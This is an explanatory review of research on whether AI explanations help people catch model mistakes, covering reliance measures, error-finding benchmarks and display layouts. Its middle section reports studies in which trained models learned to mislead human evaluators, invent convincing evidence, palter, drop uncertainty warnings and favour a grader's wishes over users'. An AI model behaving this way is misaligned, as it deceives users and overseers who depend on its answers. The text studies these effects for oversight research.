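The idea of recording a judgment before showing the explanation predates the balanced score. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to answer a question themselves, then showed them the AI's advice and let them change their answers. Without the initial answer, one can't tell whether a person who ends up agreeing with correct advice learned anything from it or already had the same answer.

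They calculate two ratios from these paired answers. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

The researchers tried this with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The program advising them was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the program. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlights and 29.6% without them. Relative self-reliance did not differ significantly (69.5% with highlights, 71.9% without).

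Without explanations, people who disagreed with the program switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answers and hardly distinguished good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as a sign that they were good at spotting wrong advice. With the highlights, people switched 38.9% of the time when the program was right and 30.5% when it was wrong. They may have distinguished good advice from bad a little better, but each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

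Either ratio alone can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given explanations with examples were more willing to take correct advice than people given explanations based on influential features. They were also less likely to keep a correct answer of their own than people who saw no explanation. A single accuracy figure could hide both effects.

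*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for a stricter separation, defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, whether or not it is right. It then compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and separately estimates how much they lose by following the AI too often or too rarely and how much they lose by failing to tell when to follow it. A general warning could at best reduce the loss from following the AI too often.

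The two ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI start with the same answer, so they can't show whether an explanation exposes an error that both have made. If the farmer in the fence example also thinks that twelve gaps need twelve posts, the assistant's answer of £96 will confirm the mistake. An explanation that states the assumption might correct both of them, but neither ratio would count that correction. The balanced score counts such cases among the wrong answers that readers accept at first.

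### Finding the faulty step

A reader can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason or by luck, so some researchers ask readers to point to the mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants looked at 42 pieces of reasoning, each with one planted error. They picked the faulty step and then chose the type of error from five options, such as an incorrect calculation or a missing step. Participants are much less likely to guess correctly on this task than on a yes-or-no question.

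*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) shows that noticing that a solution is flawed and identifying the flaw can be very different skills. It tested people and models on both, using solutions whose errors experts had described. In one set, which contained arguments about whether a computer program was correct, experts matched the reference description of the flaw in 60% of the bad arguments. When the argument reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, they matched it in only 26%, compared with 40% for the best model. These figures are low partly because experts disagree about how to describe an error, so they probably understate how often people noticed that something was wrong.

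Finding a faulty step is also different from finding a wrong answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps in models' long reasoning depended on one another and found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, many of them in lines of thought the model had dropped. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway, and the remaining errors, about one in seven, led to a wrong answer. A reader who took every faulty step in raw reasoning as a sign of a wrong answer would therefore raise many false alarms. The explanations users normally see are shorter and should contain fewer abandoned attempts, but researchers still need to decide which kind of error they want readers to catch.

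### Time and behavior

An explanation that exposes a mistake in twenty seconds is more useful than one that takes ten minutes, so a full measure should include the time a reader needs. Time alone is ambiguous, since a reader may decide quickly because the explanation is clear or because they didn't read it. One solution is to fix a time limit and compare accuracy, as Kirchner and colleagues did. Others measure legibility by whether a weaker model can use the reasoning, which avoids timing people but brings back the problems of using models as judges.

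All these measures need an answer key, which an assistant's developer rarely has for real conversations. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard use. They gave 77 participants an assistant with plausible errors built into its answers and instructions to stand by those errors if challenged. Participants used it to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They then compared the mouse and keyboard logs with how much the errors had affected each participant's final work.

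People who relied heavily on the assistant pasted whole paragraphs into the trip plan without editing them, often five or six times a minute. In the ranking task, they went back to the assistant's list for nearly every item. People who relied on it less tended to read the task before asking anything, and they edited what they pasted. Hesitation was a poor sign of independence, because some people in the high-reliance group paused for a long time and questioned the assistant's answer before the assistant persuaded them.

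These signs would be easy to collect, but they are not yet a measure. Liu and colleagues cut the logs into short segments and gave every segment the reliance score of the whole task, so the scores only loosely link a particular action to a particular accepted error. They sorted the segments into 154 groups and interpreted mainly the 18 with especially high or low reliance, and the hesitation pattern came from only nine people. They acknowledge that time pressure or lack of interest could produce the same behavior, and that they have too little data to build a working detector. Such logs might one day show where users stop checking, but someone would still have to establish which answers were wrong.

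### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these experiments need wrong answers whose errors are known in advance, and the easiest way to get them is to plant the errors. A researcher can put the same error into several versions of an explanation, so that any difference in detection comes from the version. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* explains that it used planted errors because natural ones are hard to hold constant across formats.

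But a planted error may be easier to find than a real one. If someone changes a single number in a sound calculation, the surrounding steps may contradict it, whereas a model that has misunderstood the question can be consistently wrong, leaving no contradiction to notice. Planted errors also reflect what the researcher thinks goes wrong. That study used only wrong calculations and wrong premises, so it can't show whether readers would spot a missing step, which Park and colleagues found was the hardest flaw to notice. Liu and colleagues concede that their built-in misinformation doesn't fully capture how models make things up.

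Natural errors avoid these problems, and Zhu and colleagues used them throughout. But natural errors differ from model to model, which makes the comparison between Tulu and DeepSeek hard to interpret. Someone also has to find and describe each error, which in medicine or law requires expensive experts.

The *FindTheFlaws* collection is an attempt to do that work once for many researchers. It has about 2,400 samples that annotators marked as reliable, more than half of them about Python programs. The others cover medicine, graduate-level science, university mathematics, law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the medical exam set, models made the errors by themselves, on questions chosen because models were likely to find them difficult. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions, and models wrote the flawed mathematical ones on request. For the law, surgery and Lojban sets, experts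 labelled models' solutions sentence by sentence.

Recchia and colleagues admit that introducing flaws "inevitably involves some degree of artificiality", and that the errors may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive. On their medical questions, the human benchmark was a single clinician, who identified the flaw in 34% of the bad solutions, while the best model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, identified 80%. A model judge that catches most errors is a poor stand-in for a doctor who misses two in three.

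The collection tests how well a reader finds errors in a given solution, so it does not measure explanations directly. Researchers could use it to compare explanations by rewriting each flawed solution in several ways, keeping the flaw, and seeing which version helps readers find it. Its medical set would be especially useful because the errors are natural and experts have already described them. A format that helps readers find planted errors but not natural ones would probably be of little use to a doctor.

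## Does ordinary training make a model's errors harder to see?

The natural errors that researchers can collect from a model depend partly on how developers trained it. Training on human approval may make errors rarer but also teach the model to make the remaining ones look right. A 2024 experiment with human readers seemed to confirm that models learn to do this, but critics later found serious faults in its setup.

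### Why approval might reward looking right

Raters sometimes approve a wrong answer because it looks right. A reward model trained on their ratings will tend to score such answers highly, so an assistant trained on those scores should learn to make its answers look right as well as be right.

Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, and raters approve a share $p_r$ of its right answers and $p_w$ of its wrong ones. The share of all answers that they approve is

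$$A = a\,p_r + (1-a)\,p_w.$$

If the model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, they approve 65% overall. The model can raise this to 70% by getting 60% of the questions right, or by making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve half of them. Both changes raise approval equally, so which one it learns depends on which is easier to learn. If the model has no way to find the right answers, only persuasion will raise its score. If it is nearly always right, making its wrong answers more convincing raises its score very little.

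The argument that ordinary training makes errors harder to see requires more than fallible raters. The reward model must share the raters' weaknesses, and training must find a way to exploit them that is sometimes easier than answering correctly. Answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly must also mislead people, or developers will notice the strange answers and fix the problem. This last condition sometimes fails. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier model that learned to get high automatic scores for summaries that people could barely read.

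### A test with human readers

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with hundreds of billions in some large models.

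For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest official tests for its puzzle. Each puzzle had 34 official tests on average.

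People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
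| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. This may be partly because the scoring counted "not sure" as a rejection even when the answer was right. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the results, because readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

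Changes in the reading arguments help explain the result. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and some of its invented evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader cited made-up statistics from an argument as the reason for agreeing.

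Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment. When they reran the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), traces this to the training code.

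The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them off after 482. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the passage.

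This changes what the experiment can show, because the model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward models could not check an argument against the story. Persuasion was almost the only way to get a higher score. The human readers did have the story, so the reward models were cruder judges than the people whose weaknesses they were supposed to share.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, disappeared.

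In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but withheld the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing stories therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but they cannot fully explain the reward hacking. The change of model or prompts must also have mattered. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing stories, which goes beyond what this run supports.

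They also defined reward hacking in this run as rising reward with falling accuracy. This definition excludes a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, even though Wen and colleagues described something close to that.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong after correction, and nobody has tested whether people can spot those errors. The corrected model would probably mislead people less often because it makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake could be easier or harder to notice than before.

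They did not retrain the programming model either. The code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### The original authors' reply, and what survives

When Chandna and colleagues posted their critique on the forum LessWrong, they included a reply from the original authors. In it, the original authors describe the trained models as model organisms, meaning models that researchers give some trait in order to study it. They say they deliberately used flawed rewards, but did not prompt the models to deceive people or reward them for it. They also say they did not give the reward model the passage because real raters often lack time to check a long document.

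The authors also reply that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. They accept that leading laboratories may be able to afford full-length inputs, but think many other companies still have this problem. They regard intention as a matter of degree, and still say the deception was unintended.

This defense is fair if the experiment is meant to show what flawed rewards can do, but it does little to justify the original description, "a standard RLHF pipeline", because the paper did not mention the shortened stories. A hurried rater who has the passage can still check a quotation or two, but these reward models could not check any.

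The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained, even though nobody had told the models to mislead them. Training can therefore make errors harder to see, at least when the reward depends on how an argument sounds and the model has trouble finding the right answer. Similar conditions could arise if raters judge a summary of files they haven't read, or an argument in a field they don't know. But the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, or how large the effect usually is.

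The programming result is better supported, although the reward was weak, consisting of two easy tests, and the result comes from only ten reviewers (p = 0.049 in a comparison of each reviewer's error rates). Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback rather than hired annotators' ratings.

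People may miss more errors after training because the model's wrong answers have become more persuasive, its reasoning has become harder to read, or it has stopped making the errors that were easy to spot. Wen and colleagues found signs of all three, and newer studies help to distinguish between these causes.

### More persuasive errors

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small models trained to satisfy customers in a simulated shop. A customer asks for a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant may have information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way. The table shows how often one model, based on Llama 3, claimed that the product had the feature.

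| What the assistant had been told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common. These figures imply that, before training, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that the product had the feature, compared with 39% afterwards. When the assistant had no information, it said so in 62.3% of cases before training but only 9.7% afterwards, so training largely removed a warning that could have prompted the customer to check.

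The model apparently still had the information it needed to give that warning. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. If they are right, training could make errors harder to see without reducing the model's ability to point them out.

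The models also did more paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Paltering was associated with a larger loss in the quality of evaluators' decisions after training than before it. It is especially hard for a reader to catch by checking individual statements, because each one is true.

Liang and colleagues found that four kinds of misleading language became more common by 27 to 58 percentage points in the shop, the situation the models had trained on, but by only 4 to 10 points on two other sets of questions. The exact frequencies are uncertain, because a language model identified the misleading passages and human labellers agreed with one another very little about them. The customer in the shop also has no way to verify the answer, unlike a reader who has a passage to check.

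A more recent study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety research organization Apollo Research, examines whether training can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval more generally. This is hard to detect because a model that pursues what its developers intended and one that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the score rewards the intended behavior. The researchers compare this to a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. The program may learn to run to the right without learning to look for the coin.

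To tell the two apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run. They trained each version further on invented documents to make it believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then measured whose preference it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often.

The results from Højmark and colleagues support the idea that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please whatever scores it. However, the training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the finished assistant may behave differently. The study also measured whose wishes the model followed, not whether its explanations hid mistakes. Pleasing the grader could even help users if the grader could recognize and reward explanations that exposed errors.

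### Less readable reasoning

A model can become harder to check without becoming more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the trained model's incorrect programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make a program easier to follow. Reviewers relied more on running tests because they found the code hard to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its code was clear enough that reviewers could easily find the error.

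The usual reward for a correct final answer can also leave a model with reasoning that is hard to verify or has little effect on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for the final answer. They measured two properties of its chain of thought. Causal importance is how much the model's answer changes when they cut the reasoning short. Sufficiency is how often a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the question and the reasoning together. They first deleted the final answer from the reasoning so that the second model could not copy it.

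Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and sufficiency fell on 17. The results support the paper's title, but they do not show that such training usually damages reasoning, because each measure fell on fewer than half of the puzzles. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Where it rose by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of the puzzles. On one puzzle about transforming a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a rough plan without the intermediate grids.

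This is probably because the model didn't need to write out its reasoning to solve some of these puzzles. Yu and colleagues trained it again to answer directly. On puzzles where the reasoning had scored low on both measures, it did about as well as when it was trained to reason first. The reward did little to keep the model's steps clear, since the answer barely depended on them.

This seems fairly easy to fix. Yu and colleagues took eight puzzles on which the model's reasoning was very poor and showed the model worked solutions before the reward training. Sufficiency ended at about 0.65 with 64 examples and below 0.1 with none, and accuracy also improved. Adding a reward for sufficiency also raised it without reducing accuracy. But sufficiency doesn't measure whether a reader can find an error. A chain of thought that leads clearly to a wrong answer can get a perfect score, because the second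 model only has to give the same answer twice.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito compared finished models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). They took correct chains of thought from 12 openly available models, cut each one off at various points, and gave the first part to a much smaller model to finish. They call the smaller model's average accuracy "transfer utility". The idea is that reasoning with all the necessary steps should help a weaker model more than reasoning that skips some.

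More accurate models tended to score lower on transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but ranked eleventh. The pattern is weaker than this example suggests, since Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate models outside the GPT-OSS family, ranked first and third. Calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks, the correlation is only about −0.17. The models also came from different companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training.

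Transfer utility was a better guide to whether weak models could check the reasoning. On competition mathematics, a small model's error reports were more likely to be right when the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility, and the small model also tended to catch more of the errors. On law school logic questions, the small model raised fewer false alarms on such reasoning but did not catch more errors. On graduate-level science, there was no reliable benefit once the researchers controlled for length, perhaps because the small models didn't know the relevant facts.

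Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether three existing reward models gave higher scores to this kind of legible reasoning. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores barely correlated with transfer utility (between −0.09 and +0.02). Training with these reward models would therefore give a model little incentive to write reasoning that a weaker reader could use. However, the study did not test human readers, and the long chains of thought that helped small models may tire people.

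### Fewer easy errors

Errors can also seem harder to find because training has removed the obvious ones. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. Readers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, so they catch 60 errors and accept 40. Training then removes 50 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. Readers now catch 20 of the remaining 50 errors and accept 30. The share of errors they accept has risen from 40% to 60%, even though they accept fewer wrong answers and no explanation has become more persuasive.

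Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their result can't be due to easier questions dropping out. But a model can make a different error on the same question after training. Their reviewers often looked first for code that would crash in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer such mistakes, so its incorrect programs lacked some of the faults reviewers looked for.

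The same problem affects comparisons between stronger and weaker models, including Zhu and colleagues' finding that judges rejected fewer of Tulu's wrong answers after preference training. A study could separate the effects by taking wrong answers from the untrained model and having both versions explain them. If readers accepted more of those answers with the trained model's explanations, the explanations must have become more misleading. None of these studies made that comparison with human readers.

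A more accurate model can leave users with fewer mistakes even if they accept a larger share of its wrong answers. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per 100 questions. If readers accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study with the same kind of reward model, they would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. After training, they would have to accept more than 85% of the wrong answers to end up with more mistakes.

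## Which ways of setting out the steps help people catch mistakes?

Designers can change how a model's reasoning appears on the screen without retraining the model or changing the reasoning itself. Zhu and colleagues found that changes of style did little to help model judges, but layout may matter more to people, who skim, lose their place and get tired. Experiments suggest that it does, though the layouts people like don't always help them catch mistakes.

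### Text, code and graphs

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students at two American universities the same kind of reasoning in four layouts. Each solution answered a grade-school word problem from GSM8K in four to seven steps. Most solutions contained one planted error, such as a miscopied number, a wrong operation or a missing step. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

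The plain layout showed the problem, the reasoning in paragraphs, and the answer. The other three put the problem and a short summary of its quantities on the left and the reasoning on the right, with each quantity in its own color throughout. They also had buttons for moving through the steps. One showed the reasoning as text, one step at a time. Another showed each step as a line of simplified program code, beside a panel with the current value of every variable. The third was a graph, with a node for each quantity and lines for the calculations connecting them. Each student used only one layout.

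| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any layout, so a layout could raise the score just by making students more suspicious. Each layout received only about 31 judgments of sound solutions, too few to show whether it changed how often students rejected them. Zhou and colleagues included so few sound solutions because they wanted every student to see all nine kinds of error and worried that adding nine sound solutions would tire them.

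The share of faulty steps identified is better evidence because guessing is less likely to raise it. All three interactive layouts did significantly better than plain text on this measure. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, but its separate comparisons of each layout with plain text differ as one would expect. The differences in time were not significant, and neither were the differences in accuracy among the interactive layouts.

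The students could presumably have solved most of these problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and compare the students to programmers reviewing a colleague's code. The results may therefore apply to people who understand a subject and want to check work in it, but they provide little evidence about people who don't understand the subject.

### Plans and subproblems

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* reached a less favorable conclusion about structure. Its 50 participants each saw GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, logic or factual questions in six formats: a direct answer, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, several attempts combined by a vote, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a general template applied to the case at hand. In most formats, about half of the solutions had a planted error.

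| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on sound reasoning | Faulty step identified, among people who picked a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) |
| Several attempts | 0% | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) |
| Plan and execution | 26% | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
| Subproblems | 22% | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
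| Template | 14% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) |

Participants noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the flawed solutions, whatever the format. The formats differed mainly in whether people could find the error. With step-by-step reasoning, 21 of 24 people found the faulty step, compared with 12 of 24 when the solution was set out as a plan and its execution. These totals include people who missed the error or could not choose a step. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among those who found the faulty step, 10 of 21 chose the right type of error with step-by-step reasoning, and none of 12 did with plans.

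The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The paper stresses that subproblems had 2.7 times the false-alarm rate of step-by-step reasoning, but that ratio is based on five false alarms versus two. Plans, subproblems and templates together had 14 false alarms in 73 judgments, compared with 18 in 154 for the other three formats, and even this difference could easily be due to chance.

The formats people liked and the formats that helped them also differ less than the paper suggests. Plans received 13 votes for most helpful overall, only two more than step-by-step reasoning, which got the most votes for making errors easy to detect. Participants thought subproblems were best for locating an error, and they did locate most errors in that format. Plans are the clearest case of a format that people liked but didn't help them. People also said they were least likely to check a plan before relying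 on it in a real decision, and most likely to check a direct answer.

### Why the graph helped and the plan did not

Zhou and colleagues built every layout from the same marked-up steps, whereas the six-format experiment used a different prompt for each format, so its solutions also differed in wording, length and detail. Its results may reflect how GPT-5 writes a plan as much as how plans work in general. For its factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so the test was partly different for those two.

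A graph can also show an error that a plan doesn't. In the earlier fence example, a plan might read "find the number of posts, then multiply by the price". That plan is sound, and the error would appear only when the assistant carried it out. A graph needs a node for the number of posts, so it would show 12 gaps leading to 12 posts, which is the claim the reader needs to question. A plan also adds text that the reader must match with the work below it, and people may have blamed the wrong part for an error.

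The two studies also had different baselines. The step-by-step format in the six-format experiment already divided the reasoning into about four steps, and participants chose the faulty one from a list. They did so well that a more elaborate layout could have improved their results only slightly. Plain text was harder for Zhou and colleagues' students, who had longer solutions to check and more kinds of error to find. Both results fit the idea that people find errors more easily when each step contains one small claim they can test.

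Zhou and colleagues have roughly 280 judgments of flawed solutions per layout, while the other experiment has about 25 for most formats. Neither study shows that interactivity itself helps, because neither compared a clickable graph with a static one.

### Highlighting the facts behind each step

A simpler way to help readers check a step is to connect it to the facts it uses. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the important facts in a question and use matching marks wherever those facts reappeared in the answer. Readers saw the marks as colored highlights. For comparison, the researchers removed the highlights from the same responses, so only the presentation differed. The wrong answers contained the models' own mistakes rather than planted ones.

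Sixty-three students judged these responses, half of which were wrong, and had up to two minutes for each. Each student saw either only highlighted responses or only plain ones.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time per response | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |

Highlights made people faster and more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from about 28% to 45%. Judging by the spread of the scores, this increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller increase for right answers could be.

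Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model were right 90% of the time, readers would judge about 78% of plain responses and 82% of highlighted ones correctly. But they would judge 90% correctly by accepting everything, and highlights would increase the number of wrong answers they accepted from about 2.8 to 4.5 per 100 responses.

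The highlights probably misled people because they show that a number came from the question without showing that the answer used it correctly. In the fence problem, the highlighted 60 metres, 5 metres and £8 would all match the question, but the mistake is in the number of posts, which the question doesn't give.

Zhou and colleagues borrowed matching colors for their interactive layouts, where students found more errors. This may be partly because the errors were planted. When a model misreads a question itself, it may repeat the mistake in the summary, and the colors will then match. The students who saw highlights also had no separate display of intermediate results, and nobody asked them to name a faulty step. It would be worth testing the interactive layouts on natural errors before assuming that they avoid the problem.

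Nguyen and colleagues also found that asking models to mark the facts made the models more accurate, by about 2.6 percentage points on average for arithmetic. If further tests confirm that the marks mislead readers, an assistant could use them while working and leave them out of the explanation.

### Evidence beside an explanation

Many questions depend on outside facts, which rearranging the steps can't supply. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents without leaving the page. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

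In trial sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, but the evidence was so useful that people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore had to change the task, and asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
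|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Reliance did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who saw explanations opened less of the evidence but did about as well, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages. Such explanations may save people some reading without making them accept more wrong verdicts. However, the option of doing more research carries no penalty in an experiment, and people might choose it less often in everyday use.

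Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI's output successfully. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the results can't show how people would have done without it. The experiment does show that people will read evidence when it is close at hand. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a source.

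People can also misjudge the evidence. The researchers hid where the documents came from, and some participants guessed how reliable the documents were from their writing style or whether they included statistics. One participant described siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the page identified the sources.

The order of the evidence may matter as well. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared a ranked list of sentences with the usual fixed selection. People given the ranked list read fewer sentences and verified claims more accurately. This is more promising than the result for highlights, which saved time but led people to catch fewer errors.

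### Flags on suspect steps

Users may need more than a better layout to find errors in long chains of thought. ReasonDiag, a system that Chen and colleagues built, looks for errors before the user starts reading. It splits the reasoning into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then compares factual claims with evidence from the web and translates logical steps into a formal language that a program can check. The user sees the suspect steps in red, with lines showing which later steps depend on them.

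The researchers tested the detector on 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it flagged 80% of the wrong sentences in a chain, but only 31% of its flags were correct. At those rates, in a chain with 100 checkable sentences of which 10 were wrong, it would flag about 26 sentences, 8 of them wrong. A user who checked only the flagged sentences would have far less to read but would miss two errors. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong caught fewer of the errors (66%) but produced fewer false alarms, with 43% of its flags correct.

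*ReasoningFlow* found that most errors in long reasoning never affect the final answer, so many of the correct flags may not matter either. ReasonDiag's connecting lines could help identify the flags that matter, because they show whether a suspect step leads to the answer or to an abandoned attempt.

In one case, a user examined a model's answer to a question about the 1977 New York Yankees. The model had at first qualified a player's statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps stated the same figures as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for them. The user discovered this by following the lines back from the answer. A summary of only the later steps would have left out the model's doubt.

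Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as showing an advantage over reading plain text, but they had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found. One participant said that working out why a flagged step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning, and another couldn't follow the lines when there were too many. The ratings show that people liked ReasonDiag, and the detector's scores show that it can narrow the search for errors, but whether people catch more mistakes with ReasonDiag remains untested.

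### Which features have evidence behind them

Dividing the reasoning into short, separate steps has the broadest support. Step-by-step reasoning did best in the six-format experiment, and all of Zhou and colleagues' interactive layouts divided the reasoning in some way. Showing each intermediate value probably helps too, since the two layouts with the highest scores, the graph and the code, both did this. But the interactive text did almost as well as the code, so some of the benefit may come from features that all three layouts shared, such as the summary of the problem.

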